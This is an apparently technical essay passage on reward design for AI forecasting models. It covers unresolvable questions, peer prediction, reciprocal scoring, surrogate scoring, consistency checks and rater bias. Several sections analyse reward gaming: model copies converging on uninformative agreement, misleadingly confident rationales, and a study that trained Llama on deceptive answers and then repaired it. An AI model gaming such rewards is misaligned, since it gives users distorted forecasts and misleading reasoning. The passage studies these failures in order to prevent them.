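A rater would immediately notice that the Iran rationale was two years out of date, even though its forecast earned a good Brier score. Raters could also spot a rationale that cites an article published after the forecast date. They are less reliable when judging forecasts of past events, because they may remember what happened and prefer the forecasts that match. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for ratings while the questions are still open.

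Persuasion is the main weakness of ratings, and training on past events doesn't remove it, because the rater reads the forecast during training. The raters in the earlier example deduct the squared distance between the forecast, r, and their own estimate. If they also add a small confidence bonus of 0.04 · r and their estimate is fixed at 0.5, the highest-rated forecast is 0.52. But if the forecast sways them, so that their estimate becomes 0.1 + 0.8r, a forecast of 1 moves their estimate to 0.9, and they deduct only 0.01 instead of 0.25. The highest-rated forecast is then 1.

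## Questions that never resolve

A question about 2040 resolves late, but some questions never resolve, so no scoring rule can compute a reward for forecasts on them. There are four kinds of these questions, and variations on the Anthropic question can illustrate each one.

| Kind | Example | Why it has no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1? | A court has suspended the designation, and the criteria don't cover that case |
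| Failed condition | If a court blocks the designation, will the government appeal within a month? | No court blocks it |
| Causal | Would Anthropic have more customers in December without the designation? | Only one of the two histories happens |
| Unobservable | Did most of the officials involved privately expect the designation to last? | Nobody ever finds out |

When the condition of a conditional question isn't met, the developer usually loses only data. Discarding ambiguous questions can bias the set that remains. For causal and unobservable questions, the developer needs a substitute for the outcome to score forecasts against.

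### What discarded questions leave behind

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, and the platform annulled 9% of its questions in spring 2026. They estimate a rate of about 4% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) for their own automatically written questions. That estimate is based on an expert's check of 100 questions, three of which had no usable answer. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. In the other two, the sources the criteria allowed didn't publish the required figures.

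The automatic resolver annulled only one of those three. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions overall, all because of the Claude agent that broke ties. Its Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. A resolver that annuls so rarely will label some questions Yes or No when they have no answer.

Developers of training sets tend to exclude questions that lack a clear resolution. The dataset in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* keeps only questions with an unambiguous resolution, and *Future-as-Label* drops questions on which the resolver's confidence was low. This removes wrong labels, but the remaining questions may no longer be typical.

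Suppose a developer writes 100 questions, and 40 of the events happen. The resolver can't settle 20 of the questions, 14 of which would have resolved Yes.

| | Questions | Events that happen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Discarded | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Kept | 80 | 26 | 32.5% |

A model that can't tell these questions apart learns to report 32.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too low. If the developer filters the test questions the same way, the model will look perfectly calibrated. The scoring rule is working correctly, but it rewards reporting the probability of Yes given that the question resolves, which is not what the user asked for.

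The two probabilities differ if the discarded questions have a different share of Yes answers from the rest, and there are good reasons to expect this. A crisis that stops a government from publishing unemployment figures may also raise unemployment, so discarding the affected questions removes Yes answers. A resolver that has trouble confirming that an obscure event did not happen will discard too many No answers. If 6 of the 20 discarded questions would have resolved Yes, a model trained on the rest would learn a rate of 42.5%.

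A developer who sees only the 80 outcomes knows that the overall rate of Yes answers is between 26%, if all the missing answers are No, and 46%, if they are all Yes. The width of this range equals the share of questions discarded. It would be about 36 percentage points in *FutureWorld*, where more than a third of the questions had no answer by the deadline.

Investigating a random sample of the discarded questions would narrow the range, but adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't. The same approach works for questions that are merely expensive to answer, such as whether a published experiment would replicate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even when the answer only has a chance of being checked. A developer could therefore pay for answers to a random 5% of such questions and train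 on those.

### Conditional questions

Let X be the condition and Y the event, and let the reward be the usual score if X holds and nothing if it doesn't. With q as the probability of Y given X, the expected reward for a forecast r is

P(X) · [q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0)].

The factor P(X) changes the size of the reward but not the best report, which is q. Dropping questions whose condition failed therefore causes no bias, unlike dropping ambiguous ones, because a conditional question only covers cases where the condition holds. This assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the condition. Dropping these questions does leave less data to train on. If conditions hold 10% of the time, 1,000 questions provide only about 100 outcomes.

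Even a perfect conditional forecast may provide little evidence about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

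Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The table gives the probability that deaths pass some threshold.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave | Correct conditional forecast | If a coin toss decides the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 70% | 10% | 58% | 40% |
| No mandate | 90% | 20% | 34% | 55% |

The mandate lowers the risk in both kinds of wave, yet the correct conditional forecast is 24 percentage points higher with the mandate than without it. If a coin toss decided whether to impose the mandate, the policy would not depend on severity, and the difference between the conditional forecasts would be the mandate's effect, a reduction of 15 points.

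Randomization also fixes the incentives in decision markets, where an organization asks forecasters about each action and uses their answers to choose one. The organization can score only the forecasts about the action it takes, so if it always takes the action with the best forecast, forecasters may gain by lying.

Suppose an organization will choose whichever of two policies a market rates more likely to succeed. The market gives policy A a 60% chance, which is right, and policy B 20%, but a forecaster knows that B's true chance is 50%. The market pays for improvements in Brier score over the previous forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the organization chooses A and the forecaster earns nothing, since the forecast for A was already correct. If the forecaster instead reports 40% for A and 50% for B, the organization chooses B, the false forecast for A is never scored because A is never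 tried, and the forecaster earns an expected 0.3² = 0.09.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution in which the organization chooses at random and gives every action some chance. The better-looking policy might get a 90% chance and the other 10%. The organization then divides each payment by the probability of the action it took, so the forecaster's expected payment no longer depends on which policy is more likely to be chosen. An honest forecast still earns 0.09, and the lie now earns 0.09 − 0.2² = 0.05.

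A stochastic decision rule requires an organization to sometimes take the action that looks worse, which few governments would do with a pandemic policy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences instead. The organization can then always choose the action that looks best, but it has to find good proxies.

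### Replaying history in a game

Current models may need training on conditional questions more than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditionals, and according to Alexander, the models seemed not to have fully understood the concept at the time. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, with results due within months.

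For causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and play on, as many times as they like. If a player wins 60 of 100 replays with an alliance and 45 of 100 without it, the alliance raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. More replays would reduce the error. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is also a forecasting benchmark based on simulated worlds.

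The institute wants to measure how much worse models do on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones, and hopes the gap is similar in the real world. A developer could also train on the replays, since they provide outcomes for both versions of history, including the one that would otherwise be missing. It is unknown whether a model that learned about cause and effect from Freeciv would reason better about real policies such as mask mandates.

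Another idea is to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by holding other factors fixed, such as the state of the economy before an election. Ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but feasible for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

### Peer prediction

If there is no outcome, a developer can compare forecasters with one another. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. This rewards common knowledge and discourages people from using anything only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

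Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. Suppose an unobservable event has a 50% chance of having happened, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each have private evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If Ana's evidence points to Yes, the chance that Ben's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Ana reports only Yes or No. The organizer converts a Yes into a 68% forecast that Ben will report Yes, and a No into a 32% forecast, then scores the forecast against Ben's report.

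| What they do when Ana's evidence points to Yes | Ana's expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.218 |
| Ana reports No, Ben reports honestly | 0.347 |
| Both always report Yes, whatever their evidence | 0.102 |

As long as Ben is honest, Ana does best by being honest too. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. It is a weaker guarantee than a proper scoring rule gives, because under a proper scoring rule honesty is best whatever anyone else does. The bottom row is another equilibrium, with a higher payoff. The organizer also needs to know the 50% and the 80% to make the conversion, and is unlikely to know them for a real question.

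People do find the better-paying equilibria. In an experiment Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers repeatedly play a simple peer prediction game. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a control group with fixed pay was more honest. The result may be too pessimistic for forecasting, because the game made collusion unusually easy and honesty took no effort, whereas forecasters need a reason to do research.

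### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that doesn't require the organizer to know the prior probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer k earns

ln(actual share of people who gave k / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. If everyone predicts that 10% will answer Yes, and 25% do, a Yes earns ln 2.5 = 0.92, while a No earns ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18. A minority answer can therefore win, which makes the truth serum different from a vote.

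The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes Yes will usually expect more Yes answers than the rest of the group does, and so expects Yes to be surprisingly common. Honesty is again an equilibrium if there are many participants and they share the same prior beliefs. Other equilibria give participants scores at least as high, and the original method handles only categorical answers, not probabilities.

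The experiments with people provide little evidence about how the method would work in training. In most of them, researchers told participants that honesty would maximize their score, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it makes people more accurate. But a model in training responds to the rewards it gets, so telling it that honesty maximizes its score won't help if something else earns a higher reward. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), participants got no such assurance and saw only their scores, but they still became more honest about which names they recognized on a list that included invented ones.

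Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms of this general type and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer splits forecasters with good track records into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to work carefully should do the same, because their own best estimate is usually their best guess at what a good forecast would be.

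Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can also produce equilibria in which they do little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if they agree. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium because nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If one forecaster always does the serious modeling, and the others know it, only the last equilibrium remains.

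Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. A larger team is less likely to miss the article. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it will barely move the team's median unless they share it.

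Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. Prizes were based on the outcomes in one group (the outcome group), on closeness to a panel of superforecasters in another (the reciprocal group), and on chance in a control group. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The outcome group did significantly better than the reciprocal group on a secondary measure that covered the whole range of each forecast (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

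The test was easier than the intended use. As Lehmann notes, participants were predicting the forecasts of known experts, not of a team like their own, and those experts were competing on real outcomes. The result suggests that good forecasts can substitute for outcomes, but it doesn't show that two teams with only each other as a reference would stay accurate.

Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how COVID-19 policies would affect US deaths. To avoid the problem with the mask mandate, they asked about policies that the government would adopt immediately, with everything else unchanged. The teams largely agreed on which policies would help most, but no outcome could show whether they were right.

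### Surrogate scoring rules

A developer may have a label that is often wrong but whose error rates are known. Let a be the probability that the label is Yes when the event didn't happen, and b the probability that it is No when the event did happen. If a + b is less than 1, the developer can replace an ordinary score S with

S*(r, Yes) = [(1 − a) · S(r, 1) − b · S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

S*(r, No) = [(1 − b) · S(r, 0) − a · S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

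Averaged over the label's errors, a surrogate score equals the score that the scoring rule S would give the forecast on the true outcome, so the surrogate rule is proper whenever S is. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) notes that this approach works with a biased proxy, while proxy scoring needs an unbiased one.

In the previous section's example, a resolver that misses a fifth of events that the press doesn't cover trains a model to report 40% when the true probability is 50%. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, the surrogate reward trains the model to report 0.4/0.8 = 50%.

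The method depends on accurate estimates of the resolver's error rates. If the true probability is 50% and the resolver misses two fifths of the events that happen, it labels 30% of the questions Yes. A developer who assumes it misses only one fifth will then train the model to report 37.5%. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the method to confidence in scientific claims, identifies finding a label with known error rates as the remaining challenge. The correction also adds noise, especially when the error rates a and b sum to nearly 1.

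For questions without a resolver, *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build a noisy label from other people's forecasts and estimate its error rates from the whole set of forecasts. This works if forecasters' mistakes are largely independent, because the method can't detect a mistake they all share.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a sequence as the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If the final forecast is f, a forecaster who moved the market from s to r earns

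f · ln(r/s) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)).

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because the final forecast contains little information beyond their own.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share the same prior beliefs and have independent evidence about the outcome. Forecasters who collude by leaving the forecast unchanged earn nothing, because r = s makes both logarithms zero. But the final forecast is still an opinion, so if later forecasters adopt an earlier error, the market pays those who introduced it.

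### Agreement among copies of one model

A developer applying these methods to a language model would probably use several copies of it as the forecasters. Copies share training data and therefore many of their mistakes. If Ana and Ben were copies that had read the same articles, they would nearly always give the same answer, and their loss would be close to the colluders' 0.102 whether that answer was right or wrong.

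Training makes this worse because each update changes all the copies at once. People would have to coordinate to settle on the same easily predicted answer, but copies of a model can drift toward it without communicating. If the reward is for closeness to the copies' median, a model that reports 50% on every question gets a perfect score. Giving each copy different articles would make agreement more informative, but the copies would still start from the same priors.

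Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model on general question answering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to undo the damage without using the correct answers. The participants were four copies of a Llama model, one with instructions to deceive. A very small model, with 135 million parameters, acted as the "expert" that scored each answer by how much it helped to predict another participant's answer:

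ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can teach a model something new.

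It also depended on most participants being honest. In a separate test with a larger expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted this better. Shared mistakes about the future could have the same effect as deception, since the score depends on how well answers predict one another.

The correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy was .80 in mathematics, .02 in the humanities and −.56 in general knowledge. Forecasts of world events rely heavily on general knowledge and rarely on proofs, so the mathematics results may not indicate how well peer prediction would work for them.

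### Consistency checks

Some errors in a set of forecasts can be detected without knowing the outcome. If a model gives each major US party a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast is too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) presents ten such checks. One is that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability that both happen. The paper measures violations by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

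Across models, violations of that conditional rule correlated with Brier scores on resolved questions, at .92 for human-written questions and .71 for generated ones. Part of this correlation arises because better models both break the rule less and forecast more accurately. Some other checks had almost no relationship with accuracy. The researchers also wrote 3,000 checks that developers can use now, on questions that resolve by 2028.

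A measure that tracks accuracy can stop doing so once a model is trained on it. When researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A model can also pass several consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

The simplest adjustment moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a model gives 60% to both the event and its opposite. The nearest consistent forecasts are 50% and 50%. This adjustment reduces the total extra Brier loss from 0.04 to 0.02, but it makes the correct forecast for the event wrong, because the inconsistency alone doesn't show which forecast to change.

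Contradictions are still common in models' forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

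*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports a method that improved both consistency and accuracy. For each question, a model wrote related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them, and a smaller model then read the forecasts and their rationales together and revised them. Training penalized the smaller model for Brier loss on the original questions, contradictions within each group, and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

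| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

A partition violation occurs when the probabilities of a set of exclusive outcomes don't add up to 100%. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Without the rationales, the trained reviser improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, so most of its advantage came from reading why the forecasts disagreed.

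Most of the related questions had no recorded outcomes, and the model learned about them only through their logical connection to questions that did. This suggests that training for consistency can carry information from resolved questions to logically related ones that never resolve. It helps less with a causal question that has no logical connection to anything observable.

### What human judgment adds

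Human reviewers are most useful before anyone makes a forecast. A careful reviewer can notice that a question's resolution criteria don't cover a suspended designation, or that a question about a mask mandate asks for a correlation when the user wants a cause. Rewriting the question at that stage is better than annulling it later, and the reviewer doesn't need to know the answer to do it.

People can also judge a model's reasoning when there will be no outcome to score its forecast against. In the mask example, a model might correctly report 58% with a mandate and 34% without one, and then conclude that mandates cause deaths. A rater who understands the problem would reject that rationale. The methods that compare forecasters would not reliably detect the error, because copies of a model could all make it.

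*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends combining ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. The tests would cover long-range scenarios, the quality of explanations and the likely effects of policies. The accuracy scores identify people whose judgment is worth predicting, which ties the tests partly to real outcomes.

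A developer can check a rater or a judge model in the same way, by hiding the outcomes of resolved questions, collecting ratings and comparing them with the outcomes. In the study by Karvetski and colleagues, the automated marker score fitted to the original tournament also predicted accuracy in the later dataset. This suggests that the score can transfer to new data, but every question in both datasets had an answer.

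Questions that resolve are more likely than those that don't to be about events that leave clear records, and their writers chose them partly for that reason. A judge trained on resolved questions could learn to favor rationales that cite recent data and past frequencies, which help in forecasting next month's oil price. It could then give high marks to a forecast of a policy's effect that cites the same kinds of evidence but ignores why the government adopted the policy.

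The best available test of a judge would use questions that resemble the unresolvable ones but have answers. For causal questions, the answers could come from randomized trials whose results the judge hasn't seen, or from replayed games. For unobservable ones, the answers could come from archives that were secret when people first asked the questions. If a judge did well on ordinary forecasts but poorly on these questions, the developer would know not to trust its ratings on questions that never resolve.

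## Combining outcomes with human judgment

A developer can score a forecast's probability against the outcome and add a rating of its rationale from people or a model that imitates them. Whether the combined reward is still proper depends on how the rating changes with the reported probability.

### What an added rating does to the forecast

Let h(r) be the average rating of a forecast that reports r, and let λ be the rating's weight. If the event has probability p, the expected reward is, apart from a constant,

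−(r − p)² + λ · h(r).

If h is the same for every r, as with the accuracy bonus that Chandak and colleagues added for open-ended questions, the best report is still p. If h varies with r, setting the derivative to zero gives

r = p + λ · h′(r) / 2.

Suppose raters reward decisiveness, with h(r) = |2r − 1|, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Above 50%, the slope of h is 2, so with λ = 0.1 the best report is ten percentage points too high. When the true probability is 70%, the model reports 80%, and when it is above 90%, the model reports 100%. The model never reports a probability between 40% and 60%.

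For any rating between 0 and 1, the best report is at most √λ away from p, because a larger error would reduce the expected score by more than the rating could add. That limit is 32 percentage points when λ is 0.1 and 10 points when λ is 0.01. A bonus of 0.1 is large for this field, since training with the log reward improved gpt-oss-120b's Brier score by only 0.021.

With other proper rules, the shift is λ · h′(r) / φ″(r), where φ is the convex curve from Savage's formula. For the log score, the same rating and weight move the report from 0.7 to about 0.74. The shift shrinks to zero as the report approaches 0 or 1, so the model doesn't report false certainty. The two scores use different scales, so equal weights are not strictly comparable.

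A rating can depend on the forecast probability without doing harm if the model can earn the top rating at any probability. One version of ALPHABET carries a notebook from one forecast date to the next, and Ye and colleagues include a check that the notebook agrees with the forecast. Notes that support 70% pass with a forecast of 70%, and notes that support 90% pass with a forecast of 90%, so the check doesn't favor either forecast.

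### Hiding the number from the rater

Raters who see only the rationale, like those in the geopolitical tournament, can't respond to the probability directly, but the text often reveals it. In the 2025 Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues, the model was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Its rationale called this "astronomically low" and "almost zero" before it answered 0, so a rater could infer the answer without seeing it.

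Let t be the probability that the rationale seems to imply, and suppose raters reward |2t − 1| with a weight of 0.1. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the rationale matches the reported probability r, a model that believes 70% does best by reporting 70% and writing a rationale that sounds certain, which misleads readers. A developer might penalize the mismatch by adding the term −κ(r − t)².

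| Weight on mismatch (κ) | Probability the rationale implies | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |

The penalty reduces the gap between the text and the number partly by making the number less accurate. Once κ reaches 0.5, the reported number is ten points too high, the same error it would have if the raters had seen it.

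Separating the updates may work better than hiding the number. Sarfati and colleagues describe DCPO, a method that computes separate advantages for the words that give the reasoning and those that state the confidence. A developer could adapt it so that ratings update only the rationale and the Brier reward updates only the final probability. The model would then earn its best score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports, however certain the rationale sounded. DCPO improved calibration in training on answers that software can check, but it has not been tested with ratings of forecasts.

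### Ratings in existing designs

The scoring program that Turtel and colleagues used in their 100,000-question runs penalizes gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. These penalties don't depend on the probability reported, so they don't change which probability earns the best expected score. The program's optional bonus for explanation quality is riskier, because it will distort forecasts in the way derived above if the scorer gives higher marks to explanations that sound decisive.

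The published results aren't enough to tell whether it did. Extreme forecasts were more common in the run with the program, but that run also used eleven times as many questions.

The program also sets the reward to zero if the scorer's output has a formatting error or a missing field. If this rule applies to the whole reward, a response that caused either problem would get the same reward as a perfect forecast. Giving unreadable answers a reward of zero has the same flaw.

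A judge model that grades several qualities at once can combine criteria that are safe to train on with criteria that could bias the forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a judge to evaluate forecasts on five aspects: choice of sources, evidence taken from them, synthesis, agreement between reasoning and prediction, and recognition of uncertainty. The first three needn't depend on the predicted probability, and the fourth needn't favor any particular probability. The fifth might lower the ratings of forecasts near 0% or 100%, which in training would push the model toward 50% even when near-certainty was right.

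Correcting a reward model's bias toward confidence doesn't make it safe to combine with a scoring rule. One correction by Leng and colleagues rewards confidence in answers with above-average ratings. If it were combined with a Brier reward at λ = 0.1, it would add five percentage points of confidence to a forecast whose rationale scored half a point above average, regardless of the evidence. In its original setting, the correction cut a Llama model's expected calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 on questions about everyday knowledge, but left a large error (0.349, down from 0.425) on questions that test common misconceptions.

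The first step of that repair, hiding the stated confidence from the reward model, is more useful for forecasting than the rest. A developer could take only that step, using the reward model's score to grade the rationale and the Brier score to grade the stated confidence. Any confidence expressed in the rationale's wording would still be visible to the reward model.

Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting needs some reward for reasoning because, unlike in mathematics, a model can often get a good score without a sound argument. They propose asking experts to compare pairs of rationales and training a judge on their choices, and also scoring forecasts on related questions, such as whether a presidential candidate will lead the polls in October. Because the related questions have outcomes too, scoring them can reward a coherent view of an election without human judgment. Lee and colleagues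 did not test either idea.

### Learning from outcomes and crowd forecasts

People can also contribute probabilities instead of ratings. If the model reports r and a crowd forecasts m, adding −λ(r − m)² to a Brier reward moves the best report from the true probability p to (p + λm)/(1 + λ), which lies between p and m. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for departing from market prices that is weaker for markets with few traders.

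Some ways of combining market prices with outcomes reward a model for copying the price. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues that counted a forecast as correct if it was between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. With a price of 60%, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct if the event happened. Used as a reward, this rule would favor repeating the price, because a forecast of 60% is counted as correct whatever happens, while 65% is counted as correct only if the event happens.

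*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) combines outcomes and human judgment in the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which corrects a model's forecasts without retraining that model. The calibrator is a language model with a billion parameters that takes the question and the other model's forecast as input and outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows the calibrator's uncertainty.

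In the simplest version, the calibrator outputs two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution with mean α/(α + β). (The tested version mixes five such distributions.) Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

- the log score of the mean against the outcome, with its sign reversed
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution is from a histogram of the crowd's forecasts.

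The outcome can't determine the spread of the predicted distribution. A beta distribution with α = 30 and β = 20 and a much wider one with α = 3 and β = 2 both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same log score. The crowd's disagreement provides information about the spread, but the second loss also pulls the mean toward the crowd.

Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The table shows the results for forecasts from two models.

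| Correction | Brier, Claude Sonnet 4 | ECE | AUC | Brier, Qwen3-8B | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.633 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.662 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and crowds | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.673 |

Most of the improvement came from outcomes, and adding crowd forecasts lowered the Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.003. Since 83% of the test questions resolved No, always forecasting 17% would have scored 0.141. The corrected Qwen3-8B was barely better than that, but it still beat OpenForecaster, an outcome-trained version of the same model, which scored 0.157. Applying the calibrator to OpenForecaster lowered its score to 0.136.

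In a separate comparison, training the calibrator on crowd forecasts alone worked about as well as training on outcomes alone (0.125 against 0.127 for Claude's forecasts). This doesn't show that human judgment can replace outcomes in general, because the crowd's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions, far better than any of the models. For Polymarket, the "crowd" was a histogram of prices between the market's opening and its close, so it could include prices from after much of the news had come out. The Polymarket labels are therefore more like the later prices discussed above than opinions formed on the forecast date.

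The calibrator also inherits the crowd's biases. When the researchers moved every crowd forecast halfway to 50%, the Brier score for Claude rose to 0.157, worse than with no correction, even though the calibrator was still learning from outcomes too. AUC stayed at 0.733, so the change mainly distorted the probability scale. Lowering every crowd forecast by ten points did no harm, probably because most of the events didn't happen.

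On 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi, the calibrator improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228. Platt scaling worsened it to 0.251, which suggests that simple recalibration can fail when the questions come from a new source. Giving the calibrator the rationale as well as the forecast hardly helped; for Claude, AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.745.

### Testing and weighting judges

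Before using a judge's ratings in training, a developer should test whether they predict accuracy, which is a separate question from whether they agree with people's ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, human raters scored 170 forecasts with the judge's rubric, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of less than half a point on a scale with a maximum of 4. The judge could therefore stand in for those raters, but neither set of ratings had been compared with outcomes.

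To make that comparison, a developer can use human ratings from before the questions resolved, or a judge model's ratings on questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff. The developer can measure accuracy relative to the crowd, as Karvetski and colleagues did. The number of questions matters more than the number of ratings, because all forecasts on a question share one outcome. Karvetski and colleagues' rated tournament rationales cover only 87 questions, and their Team Dynamics data cover 24.

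A regression can then set the weights. Suppose two judges' ratings have correlations a and b with accuracy, and c with each other. If all the measures are standardized, the best weight for the first judge is (a − bc)/(1 − c²). The published correlations for individual forecasts give very different weights in the two datasets.

| Dataset | Weight on markers | Weight on human ratings | Correlation, better judge alone | Correlation, both |
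|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.22 | 0.03 | .23 | .23 |
| Team Dynamics | 0.12 | 0.16 | .19 | .22 |

Human ratings add almost nothing to the automated markers in the tournament, but they should get the larger weight in Team Dynamics. A developer therefore can't copy weights from one rubric or group of raters to another. Adding a similar judge may not help much. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged marker scores based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts stayed at .19.

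They also tested selecting forecasters instead of judges. From the first thirty forecasts on each question, they kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest on some indicator and combined them. Ranking people by past accuracy, or by the average quality of their rationales, gave the clearest gains. Ranking forecasts by the quality of their individual rationales helped little, especially when they took the median, which already limits the influence of bad forecasts.

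Individual ratings are more useful for screening out weak reasoning. When tournament forecasts were divided into nine equal groups by marker score, the lowest group had Brier scores 0.18 worse than the crowd's. In the third-lowest group, the gap was only 0.05, and accuracy rose much more slowly after that. A developer could discard the lowest-rated rollouts before each update, so that a badly reasoned forecast doesn't earn a reward by luck. No forecasting experiment seems to have tested this.

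Raters must not use the outcome when deciding which forecasts to discard. If they knew the results and discarded a fifth of the forecasts on events that didn't happen, but none on events that did, events with a 70% chance would appear to happen about 74% of the time in the remaining data. Raters should also ignore the reported probability, or the model will adjust its forecasts to avoid being discarded.

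A judge that passes these tests may, like a consistency check, stop tracking accuracy once a model trains on it. The markers are only correlated with accuracy, so a model could learn to produce them without forecasting any better. In a randomized experiment during the tournament, training in probability led forecasters to write rationales with more statistical reasoning and more facts, but this does not show that rewarding such rationales improves forecasts. Developers would need to keep testing the judge on new rationales from the model as it trains.

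### Who should do what

The evidence favors giving people and automatic scores separate jobs.

| Job | Who or what does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
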